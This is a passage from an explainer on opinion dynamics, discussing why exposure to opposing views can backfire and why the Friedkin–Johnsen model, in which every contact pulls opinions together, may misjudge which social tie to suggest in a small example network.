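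These findings may differ because the studies involved different kinds of contact. Following a suggested account is more like reading a stream of opposing posts than talking to someone. But exposure to the other side doesn't always backfire. The changed feed in the Facebook experiment also showed people more posts from the other side, without measurably changing their attitudes.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model can't represent such a backlash, because in the model every contact pulls people closer together. If Hugo's posts made Ada keener on the bypass, the tie that looked best in the table of eight people could be the worst one to suggest. Introducing Dan and Finn, who both know Eve, might be safer, even though the model predicts a smaller benefit.
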